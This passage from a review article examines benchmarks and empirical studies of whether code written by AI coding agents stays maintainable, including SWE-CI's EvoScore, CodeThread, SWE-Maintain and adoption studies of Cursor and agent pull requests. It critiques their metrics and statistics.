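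*a*(*c*) = (*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)) ÷ *n*(*c*₀), if it passes fewer.

If the starting version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100, code that passes 90 has closed half the gap and scores 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Code that passes 60 scores −20 ÷ 80 = −0.25. The score is 1 when the agent's code reaches the target and −1 when it passes no tests.

The count is net, so an agent that makes 15 new tests pass and breaks 5 old ones scores 0.5, the same as an agent that makes 10 pass and breaks none.

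EvoScore is a weighted average of the normalised change over all *N* rounds:

*e* = Σ γ^*i* *a*(*c*ᵢ) ÷ Σ γ^*i*, for *i* from 1 to *N*.

Every round counts equally when γ = 1, and a larger γ gives later rounds more weight, on the reasoning that code is maintainable if it stays easy to change. Two runs of three rounds show the effect.

| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
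|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

When γ is 2, the three rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8. Run A scores (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.4) ÷ 14 = 0.47, and the same calculation gives 0.63 for run B. Run A started faster but got worse in the last round, while run B kept improving, so it seems right to prefer B.

However, raising γ to favour the long term also makes EvoScore more like an ordinary benchmark that grades the finished code once. In a run of 20 rounds with γ = 2, the last round carries half the total weight and the last three carry seven-eighths. Chen and colleagues describe the share of tasks fully solved by the end as EvoScore's limiting case.

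### Scores and regressions

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies in early 2026. Within each company, newer models always scored higher, and the gains were largest among models released that year. Anthropic's Claude Opus models led throughout, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, also did well. Most models fully solved fewer than half the tasks.

When γ was changed to give later rounds more weight, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax dropped in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how much companies emphasise maintainability, perhaps because of how they train their models. But a model will also drop if it makes quick progress and then gets stuck on the hardest requirements, even if its code is maintainable.

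The paper also reports a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the model never broke a test that had been passing. The rate was below 25 per cent for most models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50 per cent. The standard is demanding because, as Skylenage notes, a task still counts against a model that repairs the regression in a later round.

The zero-regression rate also depends on how many rounds an agent uses. If two agents each have a 7 per cent chance of breaking something in any one round, an agent that finishes its tasks in four rounds will avoid all regressions in 75 per cent of them, while one that uses all 20 rounds will do so in only 23 per cent. In SWE-CI the stronger models finished early and the weaker ones tended to use up their rounds, so some of the difference in their zero-regression rates probably comes from the number of rounds. A rate per round would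 be a fairer comparison of how likely the models are to break something.

Regressions became more common as the run went on for 12 of the 20 models. This is little evidence that the code was generally getting worse, because 20 coin tosses produce at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. For 11 models, each regression also tended to affect fewer tests in later rounds.

### Tidy lines and a lower index

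Chen and colleagues also ran two static checks on the tasks that each model solved, comparing its code with the human target version. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the human code on Pylint, which mostly scores conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. The paper concludes that models write code that looks clean but is needlessly complex.

The result goes in the same direction for all 20 models, which is unlikely to be chance, but there are less worrying explanations for it. Van Deursen showed that the index falls mainly as code gets longer, and programmers who spent 233 days on a project may well have split up some long files and functions, which the agents had instructions not to do. The comparison also counts only wins and losses, so a model that is always slightly behind looks as bad as one that is far behind.

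The agents also changed fewer lines than the humans. Chen and colleagues interpret the extra human lines as "purposeful investments in code quality". Some may be, but the humans also did work that no target test covers and that an agent had no reason to attempt. The benchmark would need to compare agents and humans on the same requirements to distinguish investment from unrelated work.

### Does a high EvoScore mean maintainable code?

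EvoScore is based on the assumption that if an agent keeps passing more tests, its earlier code must have been easy to extend. But the same agent also does the later work, so it may score higher because it is better at solving hard problems.

A hypothetical project needs ten new features, each in a separate file, so no feature touches the code for another. Each feature has the same number of tests. Two agents both add the four easiest features in the first round. The weaker one adds one more in the second round and then gets stuck, scoring 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The stronger one adds three more and then two, scoring 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With γ = 2, their EvoScores are 0.49 and 0.77. Neither agent had to change code it had written, so none of that difference can be due to maintainability.

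Several of the paper's findings fit this explanation. Models made most of their progress in the first four rounds, which Chen and colleagues attribute to models meeting the easy requirements first while the hard ones accumulated. They also found that extra rounds did not help the weaker models, and concluded that those models were limited by their capability. Both of their explanations may be right, but neither concerns the quality of the earlier code.

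In the most extreme case, an agent passes every test in its first round and gets a perfect EvoScore of 1, although nobody has built anything on its code.

The inference may still be true. Features in real projects overlap, and an agent that has written the delivery rule in three places may well have trouble with it in round nine. But Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* that a single run cannot separate the difficulty of a later task from the effect of the code an agent inherited. One remedy is to stop every model after, say, five rounds and have the same agent add the same remaining feature to each resulting codebase. If that agent did better on some codebases than others, differences in ability could not be the reason.

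### Whole releases and longer chains

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) resembles SWE-CI but has no rounds. In each of its 48 tasks, drawn from seven Python projects, an agent must turn one release into the next. The agent receives the release notes, with the text of any linked issues and pull requests, and the tests grade only the final code. The average reference patch changes 611 lines in 21 files.

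The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 12 tasks (25 per cent), only one more than GPT-5.2 (22.92 per cent). GPT-5.2 solved 72.80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a difference far too large to be due to chance. These results show that agents struggle with large assignments, but we can learn little about maintainability from them, because no later task builds on an agent's solution. Le and colleagues say that their measure of partial progress does not fully capture maintainability either.

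The newest scores for long chains of work come from a different benchmark, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026). Published in November, it has 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that an agent completes on top of its own code. In one task, the agent updates a Lua interpreter to support successive versions of the language, from 5.1 to 5.5. The requirements change between steps, unlike SWE-CI's targets, because Lua 5.3 alters the results of some arithmetic and the agent has to revise behaviour that an earlier step required. Each step has a limit of two to four hours.

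A task counts as solved only if the agent completes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 18.5 per cent, and 38 of the 69 tasks went unsolved by all nine models. As in SWE-CoWork, the all-or-nothing rule explains much of why scores are low. The tasks average more than eight steps, so an agent that completed 82 per cent of steps would finish only about 19 per cent of tasks, even if its code never got harder to work with.

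### EvoClaw: the same milestones, alone and in sequence

EvoClaw, since renamed *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), includes at least part of the comparison that SWE-CI lacks. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of commits with one purpose, and identifies which milestones depend on which. Agents attempted the milestones both separately, starting each from the project's own code, and in sequence, building on the code they had already written.

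Scores fell from over 80 per cent when models attempted milestones in isolation to at most 38.03 per cent when they attempted them in sequence. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the highest score in sequence. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 to 21.1 per cent. The milestones were the same in both settings, so harder later milestones cannot explain the fall.

*Agentic Software* (2026) describes this as a collapse in success rates, but the figures are not pass rates. Each milestone's score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the fail-to-pass tests that the agent's code passes. Precision compares the tests it fixed with those it broke:

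precision = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. An average milestone has about 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 1 per cent of the old ones, or 62. Its recall is 1, its precision is 18 ÷ 80 = 0.225, and its score is 0.37. A score close to the best in the benchmark can therefore come from code that passes every new test and 99 per cent of the old ones. No agent passed every test in more than 13.37 per cent of the milestones.

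As the sequences went on, agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but precision levelled off because regressions accumulated faster than the agents repaired them. One early mistake could keep the same tests failing at every later milestone. Deng and colleagues had a language model classify the original faults behind Claude Opus 4.6's failures. Logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program incorrectly, accounted for about 57 per cent of the recorded failures.

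As in EvoCode-Bench, an agent that works in sequence inherits both its own bugs and its own design, so the drop from 80 to 38 per cent doesn't show how much each contributed.

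## CodeThread and SWE-Maintain: does building on agent code make later work harder?

Researchers can isolate the effect of inherited code by giving an agent the same task twice, once starting from human-written code and once from agent-written code, and grading both attempts with the same tests. Only the starting code differs, so any consistent difference in the results must come from it. CodeThread (Patel et al., June 2026) and SWE-Maintain (Pan et al., October 2026) both use this method.

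### How CodeThread builds a comparison

CodeThread takes tasks from existing benchmarks and adds a step before the agent sees the issue.

1. The researchers delete the bodies of functions related to the issue and leave their names and parameters in place.
2. A language model that can see the original code describes what each function did. An agent writes new bodies from the description.
3. The researchers run the tests. They keep the new code only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests, so the old features work again, and fails all the fail-to-pass tests, so the agent hasn't fixed the issue by accident.
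4. The agent then works on the original issue twice, once starting from its own code and once from the project's.

For an issue about raising the online shop's free-delivery threshold, the agent would first write its own version of `ships_free`. It would then raise the threshold in that version and, separately, in the human-written one.

The descriptions leave the agent few design decisions. The description of `_cstack`, a function in the astronomy library Astropy, lists the inputs, errors and edge cases, then gives four implementation steps that name the helper functions to call. The tasks involve three or four functions on average. CodeThread therefore compares the code inside functions and would mostly fail to detect a badly designed program.

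The filter may also affect the results. Patel and colleagues write that it keeps a large majority of tasks, but their detailed results cover only 186 to 233 of the 441 eligible tasks from SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model.

### CodeThread's results

Patel and colleagues tested four models with the same agent software. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixes in seven programming languages) and FeatBench (new features for Python projects). The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, when a model built on its own code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks that remained for all four models after filtering. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

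| Model | Verified (99 tasks) | Multilingual (32) | Pro (259) | FeatBench (16) | All (406) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 | −6.2 |

The largest drop was GLM 4.7's on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent. Over all models and tasks, the pass rate fell by about 5.5 points, from 51.2 to 45.8 per cent. GPT-5 is the main exception, because it solved 187 of the 406 tasks from either starting point. Claude's gain on FeatBench was one task out of 16, and GPT-5's 12.5-point loss there was two tasks.

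The average drop was 8.2 points on refactoring tasks, 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes. Refactoring may suffer more because it depends more on the existing code, but there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and results ranged from a 15.7-point loss to a 2.9-point gain across models.

Each model had one attempt from each starting point, so luck affected individual results. In the full data, agents solved the task from one starting point but not the other in 454 cases. They succeeded from human code in 292 of these and from agent code in 162, more than a third. Luck alone would split such cases about evenly, so the disadvantage of starting from agent code is very probably real.

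Memorisation could also favour the human code. An agent that has seen a benchmark's reference patch in training can apply it directly to the original code, but may have to adapt it to a rewritten version. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI found less memorisation on Pro than on Verified, yet the average loss was larger on Pro, at 6.7 points against 3.8.

### What predicted the failures?

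Patel and colleagues looked for causes using logistic regression on the 405 of 454 split cases that had complete data. The regression estimates how much each feature changes the odds that the agent succeeded on human code and failed on its own code, when the other features stay the same.

They tested twelve features. Eight came from comparing the two versions on four static metrics, both before and after the agent worked on the issue. The metrics were cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume, the number of statements, and cognitive complexity, which gives extra weight to nested conditions. The other four features were the overlap between the files edited in the two attempts, the overlap between the functions edited, the difficulty of the task, and whether the agent's rewrite had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors.

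None of the metrics for the rewritten code predicted which version would fail. Their odds ratios lay between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no effect. But the 95 per cent interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so complexity could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

In split cases, the odds that human code was the better start were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed input checks or error handling (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if human code is the better start in 60 of 100 split cases when the agent leaves these unchanged, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.83 gives odds of about 2.75, or about 73 cases in 100, when the agent changes them.

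One example comes from a C program that manages a cluster of database servers. A function moves a block of data from one server to another. In outline, the two versions handle a failed move like this:

```c
/* Human version */
if (!moved) return 0;

/* Agent's version */
if (!moved) {
    if (!has_expected_words(error)) return 0;
    print(error);      /* then carry on */
}
```

The human version always reports the failure to the calling code. The agent's version checks the error message for certain words and, if it finds them, prints the message and continues. Both versions passed the existing tests. When the agent worked on the issue, it left the agent-written version in place, and a test for the issue failed as a result.

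Two other features were statistically significant. Human code was more often the better starting point on easier tasks and on tasks where the agent's second patch added more statements to its own code than to the human code. The larger patch may be a symptom rather than a cause, since an agent that is struggling may write more code.

Together, the features explain little. McFadden's R² was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means the model predicts no better than the overall split and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The result for input checks and error handling is also uncertain, because with twelve features there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that at least one would look that strong by luck. An LLM judge examined 262 cases where only the human version led to success and the agent's rewrite differed in more than style. It traced the failed test to the difference in 54 cases (21 per cent) and found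 no such link in 195.

The judge's labels seem adequate for this purpose. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with the judge in 48 cases on whether the rewrite had changed input checks or error handling, though they could see the judge's answer. A second judge's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

Whether a function reports an error is part of its behaviour, so a suitable test could have caught the change before the agent started on the issue. The clearest cause that CodeThread identified is therefore a gap in the tests, not a flaw in the code's structure.

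### SWE-Maintain: three changes in a row

Pan and colleagues built 100 episodes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three changes the project's developers made, in their original order. An agent makes the first change, builds the second on its own result, and builds the third on top of both. For comparison, it also attempts the second and third changes starting from the developers' code.

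The agent starts each task in a new session, with its earlier code but no memory of writing it, and never sees the tests. Before accepting an episode, the researchers applied the developers' patches in order and checked that earlier tests kept passing, except where a later change had deliberately made a test obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during an agent's episode, the agent's code caused the failure.

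Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at a second or third task. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals, when agents started from their own code.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
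|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not yet solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks on their own code. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Both attempts at the first task start from identical code, so any difference there comes from luck. The attempts that began an agent's own sequence did 1.8 points better on that task, so bad luck doesn't explain the later losses.

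When agents built on their own earlier code, two-thirds of the repositories they started from already failed earlier tests. These cases account for about nine-tenths of the 5.6-point loss. In one project, which reads files that list code changes, an agent had to add a function that accepts the list as text. Its code discarded the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task needed similar logic elsewhere, so the agent copied the faulty line and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

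Some inherited failures are weak evidence of the quality of the code. In 28 per cent of inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 26 per cent, the tests looked for a name that didn't exist or called a function with the wrong arguments, which can be as unfair as the Pylint test in SWE-bench Verified. But the share of new tasks that agents solved was still 4.4 percentage points lower when the inherited code ran normally but gave wrong results.

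The 14-point loss overstates how much harder building on agent code makes later work, because it includes old failures that the agents weren't told to fix and had no tests to detect. Only 1.9 per cent of the tasks that started from failing code ended with every test passing. In a real project, the tests for an accepted change would normally be in the repository, where the next agent could run them.

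### When the inherited code passes its tests

SWE-Maintain comes closest to testing structure alone in the 619 pairs in the table's last row. In these pairs, both the agents' code and the developers' code passed all the earlier tests, and the new task still needed doing. Agents completed the new task and kept the earlier tests passing in 57.0 per cent of cases on their own code and 54.3 per cent on the developers'. The interval for the difference, −0.5 to +6.1 points, includes zero but extends only half a point towards a disadvantage for agent code.

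Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code is as good a starting point as the developers' own. The evidence is weaker if we count only whether agents solved the new task. They did 1.1 points worse when building on their own code, and the interval includes a loss of up to 3.8 points. The combined measure favours agent-written code because agents broke earlier tests less often when building on it.

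The 619 pairs are also skewed toward easy tasks, because agents were more likely to pass the earlier tests on those, and easy tasks may offer little opportunity to create a bad structure. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that the comparison therefore can't show how much agents would gain if someone repaired the failing repositories. The projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. The typical reference patch changes 17 lines, so technical debt has little time to accumulate over three changes.

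One case does show the kind of harm that critics of pass rates describe. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined the missing name once for the whole file. The agent changed only the places its task exercised, and its code passed the tests for that task and the next. Code the project added later used `xrange` elsewhere in the file, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task then failed. The comparison is slightly unfair, because programmers working on the agent's version would have known that `xrange` wasn't available.

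### What this does to the case against pass rates

Most of the 5.6-point loss follows patches that an ordinary pass rate already counts as failures. The agents passed the first task's tests only about 43 per cent of the time, so more than half of the second tasks started from failed patches. Few projects would knowingly merge such code and ask an agent to build on it. The loss is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the critics' view that a benchmark that always starts from human code overstates how well agents sustain a series of changes.

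SWE-Maintain finds no clear disadvantage to building on agent patches that pass their tests, which are the patches the critics are concerned about. Hidden differences between passing patches seem to be rare or to cancel out over a few small changes. In this setting, running all the earlier tests after every change would prevent more problems than inspecting the code's structure.

CodeThread is the main reason not to extend this conclusion to all agent code. It also keeps only code that passes the old tests, but it finds a loss of about 5.5 points, which is outside SWE-Maintain's interval for comparable code. CodeThread's issues concern the functions the agent has just rewritten, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier changes. CodeThread also uses larger projects and older models. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and neither study varies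 them separately.

### Does tidier code help an agent?

A more direct way to test structure is to keep a program's behaviour the same and change only how clean its code is. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, prepared six pairs of repositories to do this. Agents created three pairs by making a clean repository messier, duplicating logic and merging functions, and the other three by cleaning up a messy one. Both versions in a pair had to pass essentially the same tests. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

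The cleanliness of the code didn't affect the correctness of the agent's work, which passed an average of 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 per cent on the messier code. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool that defined cleanliness in the experiment, so this result was not in their employer's interest.

The agent did use about 7 per cent fewer input tokens on the cleaner code, and it returned to files it had already edited 34 per cent less often. In technical-debt terms, these savings are interest avoided. But the token saving is uncertain. Token use also differed by 3.8 per cent on six control tasks, which involved code that was identical in both versions. Of the other 27 tasks, 16 took fewer tokens on the cleaner code and 11 took more. The drop in repeated visits is more convincing because it appeared in all six pairs.

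The effect depends on the kind of clean-up. In one Java library, the clean-up replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and used 35 per cent fewer tokens. In another project, the clean-up left the central logic alone and moved the surrounding work into more functions, and the agent used 8 per cent more tokens.

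SWE-Maintain also tests whether static measures predict later trouble. In 36 of the 619 pairs, the agent succeeded only when it started from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program it affected, and none predicted these failures. In 53 other pairs, the agent succeeded only when it started from its own code. This was more likely when its earlier change had been simpler than the developers', and also when that change had touched functions that the next task needed. With so few cases, these results are only exploratory.

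Weaker models seem more sensitive to code quality. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor short programs from coding competitions. They rated each program with CodeHealth, a metric CodeScene designed to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. Five medium-sized models broke unhealthy programs 9 to 15 percentage points more often than healthy ones. The difference was 2.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 for Claude Code, but their sample was smaller and neither difference was statistically significant. Even for the medium-sized models, CodeHealth, program length and the model's own uncertainty together predicted failures only slightly better than chance.

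### People who inherit AI-assisted code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding experiment on people earlier, in *Echoes of AI*. The programmers, 95 per cent of them professionals, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, participants added a feature either with or without AI assistants. In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

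People who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to finish, compared with 173 minutes for the rest. The 37-minute difference isn't statistically significant, because its interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Average CodeHealth afterwards was 8.49 out of 10 for the first group and 8.44 for the second, and median test coverage was 70 per cent in both.

These results rule out very little. The researchers had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half the participants took breaks, so many of the completion times are their own estimates. Only a third of those assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and if difficult code made people give up, the completion times would not show it.

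The experiment also took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT to help with code they were writing themselves. None handed the whole task to an agent. Everyone in the second phase received code that had passed its acceptance tests, so the finding is consistent with SWE-Maintain's result for passing code but does not cover inheriting faults that tests have already exposed.

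Borg and colleagues randomly assigned participants only in the second phase. In the first phase, participants mostly chose whether to use AI, and the AI group contained more Java beginners. The researchers adjusted for skill in part of their analysis and still found no clear effect of AI use on the time the next person needed.

Programmers may also have trouble extending code that an agent wrote for them, a problem close to what Cunningham meant by debt. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who worked with agents completed their first task more accurately than people who used chatbots, but did much worse on questions about their own code. They were somewhat better at extending that code without the agent, but worse once the researchers accounted for their more accurate starting code. *Echoes of AI* couldn't detect this problem because everyone in its second phase was new to the code.

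### Ease for agents or ease for people?

The ISO standard defines maintainability relative to a product's "intended maintainers", so the right way to judge it depends on who will maintain the code. Currently, people do most of the maintenance, even on code that agents wrote. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found that human developers made the large majority of later changes to AI-generated files in 100 popular repositories.

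Agents are much more convenient to test than people. Pan and colleagues could run nearly 2,000 paired comparisons, while Borg and colleagues struggled to get 75 people through one task. An agent can also repeat a task with no memory of its earlier attempt, which a person can't.

But agents are an unstable measure of maintainability, because the same code will seem more maintainable as they improve. Each model also extends its own code, as in SWE-CI, so GPT-5's lack of a gap in CodeThread could mean either that it wrote better code than GLM 4.7 or that it was better at extending the code it had written. Having each model extend the other's code would distinguish these explanations, but neither CodeThread nor SWE-Maintain did so.

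Code that is easy for agents to change can also be hard for people to change. An agent can easily search a whole repository for every copy of a delivery rule, while a person may overlook one. In *Echoes of AI*, 79 per cent of the AI-assisted solutions added comments, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Borg and colleagues suggest that superficial comments may help a language model make later changes but are of little use to human readers.

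If people still review a project's code and answer for its faults, the better standard is how easily people can work with that code. Results from agents are a substitute, and nobody has yet established how accurate they are. Patel and colleagues considered having programmers extend the agents' code in CodeThread but decided this would require too many recruits. They suggest a smaller study on selected tasks, which could show whether people and agents have trouble with the same code.

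## Agent-written code in real projects

Controlled experiments involve small programs and a few changes, which leaves little time for maintenance problems to build up. Real projects run for years, and their histories record what people later had to fix. But people choose which projects and tasks to use AI for, so researchers have to work out what would have happened without it.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

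Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects that contained instruction files for Cursor and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects with at least 10 stars that had adopted Cursor by March 2025. Half of these projects had three or fewer contributors.

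Growing projects collect more warnings with or without AI, so comparing each project only before and after adoption would be misleading. The researchers matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main language and a similar age and recent activity. They then compared how much warnings changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if adopters went from 100 warnings to 150 on average while similar projects went from 100 to 120 over the same months, the adopters would probably have gained about 20 warnings anyway, so the estimated effect of adoption would be 30.

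This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without Cursor. Their paths before adoption were similar enough to pass a statistical test, but a team may adopt Cursor because it is about to start a burst of work, and no test of earlier months can rule that out.

The warnings came from SonarQube, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. SonarQube also calculated each project's total cognitive complexity. The table shows the average change after adoption, along with results from a second statistical method in the paper's appendix.

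| Outcome | Main method | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +53.6% |
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30.3% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | −3.8% (not significant) |

Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. In the main analysis, the extra warnings and complexity remained.

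Much of the increase came from having more code. In an analysis that accounted for growth in the codebase, adopters had no more warnings than other projects, though their code was still 9 per cent more complex. Roughly estimated from the same analysis, 42 per cent more complexity would reduce the lines a project adds in the next month by about a fifth. This reduction is too small to cancel the initial gain, and He and colleagues suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

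The alternative method, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, casts doubt on the quality results. The researchers suggest that these monthly groups were too small to reveal a real increase. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 95 per cent intervals implied by the published standard errors reach only +14 per cent for warnings and +20 per cent for complexity, well below the main estimates. The methods also differ in whether they adjust for changes in a project after adoption, and statisticians disagree about when this adjustment helps.

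*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the main method to 518 projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. Warnings rose by about 18 per cent. Complexity rose by 35 per cent where the agent was the project's first visible AI tool and by 43 per cent where developers had already used an AI editor. Only the first group had a lasting gain in speed. In the second group, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of the difference.

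The instructions a project gives its agents may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that warnings and complexity increased less in projects with more developed instructions, though those projects may also have used better models.

Neither adoption study found a significant increase in duplicated lines. The analytics company GitClear reports a rising share of copied code, but Kadam treats its data as weaker evidence than academic research.

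### How long the warnings last

A warning matters little if someone soon removes the code that caused it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced individual problems from 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars each. Each commit's record named one of five AI tools as author or co-author. The researchers ran code-checking tools on the files before and after each commit, counted new problems on the lines it changed, and looked for the same problems in the latest version of the project.

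About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one problem, ranging from 7.5 per cent for GitHub Copilot to 14.8 per cent for Google's Gemini. Of the 484,366 problems, 89 per cent were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong, such as unused variables. AI commits removed slightly more smells (439,817) than they added (432,748).

They did worse on correctness and security, adding more problems of both kinds than they fixed. In one case, the agent Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. A test that ran the line would have caught the mistake immediately.

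Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 per cent remained in the latest version. The share varied little with age, from 21.3 per cent of problems less than three months old to 22.8 per cent of those more than nine months old. Most of these problems therefore seem to disappear early, while the rest remain.

The count treats a problem as resolved if someone deleted the file, so some of the problems that disappeared were not repaired. The search also covered side branches, so some of the code may never have reached the main version. In manual checks of 99 problems, about 86 per cent were real and the survival label was correct for 85 per cent.

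The study has no human comparison group because developers often use AI without recording it, which would make a supposedly human sample unreliable. It can therefore show that AI tools leave many lasting warnings in popular projects, but not that people would have left fewer. The number of surviving problems passed 100,000 in February 2026, but the number of AI commits was also rising fast.

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 bug fixes by agents that maintainers had merged into Python projects. They ran SonarQube before and after each merge and found that 190 of the fixes (16 per cent) introduced at least one new problem.

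| Agent | Merged fixes | Introduced a problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 20.8% |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% |

Most of the variation reflects patch size. The number of problems per thousand changed lines did not differ significantly between agents. Of the 1,190 problems, 1,059 were code smells, most often repeated pieces of text and overly complex functions. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube rated 41 of them in its most severe class. Nearly half of the bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments.

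Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. That is fair, but five out of six fixes introduced no problems that SonarQube could detect, and this study, too, lacks a human baseline. It also doesn't follow the code after the merge, so it doesn't show whether anyone later spent time on these problems. Static metrics were poor predictors of later failures in the controlled experiments, which is another reason not to treat a count of warnings as a measure of maintenance work.

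### Do people have to fix agent code more often?

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) comes closer to measuring upkeep. It followed lines of code added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or deleted them. Overall, later commits changed or deleted agent-written lines at an 11 per cent higher rate than human-written lines in the same project, but the uncertainty interval runs from 15 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher.

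The rate of corrections was 49 per cent higher in agent code than in human code (interval 5 to 112 per cent). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of agent-written lines and 2.7 per cent of human-written ones. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. Relative to human code, agent code changed more in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

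This result depends on how commits are classified as corrections. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeated five published analyses on 854,139 lines from 215 projects. Like Xia and Miller, it found no significant overall difference between agent and human code within projects, but its finding about corrections changed with the classification method. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (kappa 0.38), while language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their method agreed closely with one author's labels for 100 commits. Their method may be better than the rules Rahman and colleagues tested, but the 49 per cent figure needs confirmation.

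Even the share of commits that fix bugs can be misleading. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that this share rose after projects adopted agents, mainly because the total number of commits fell.

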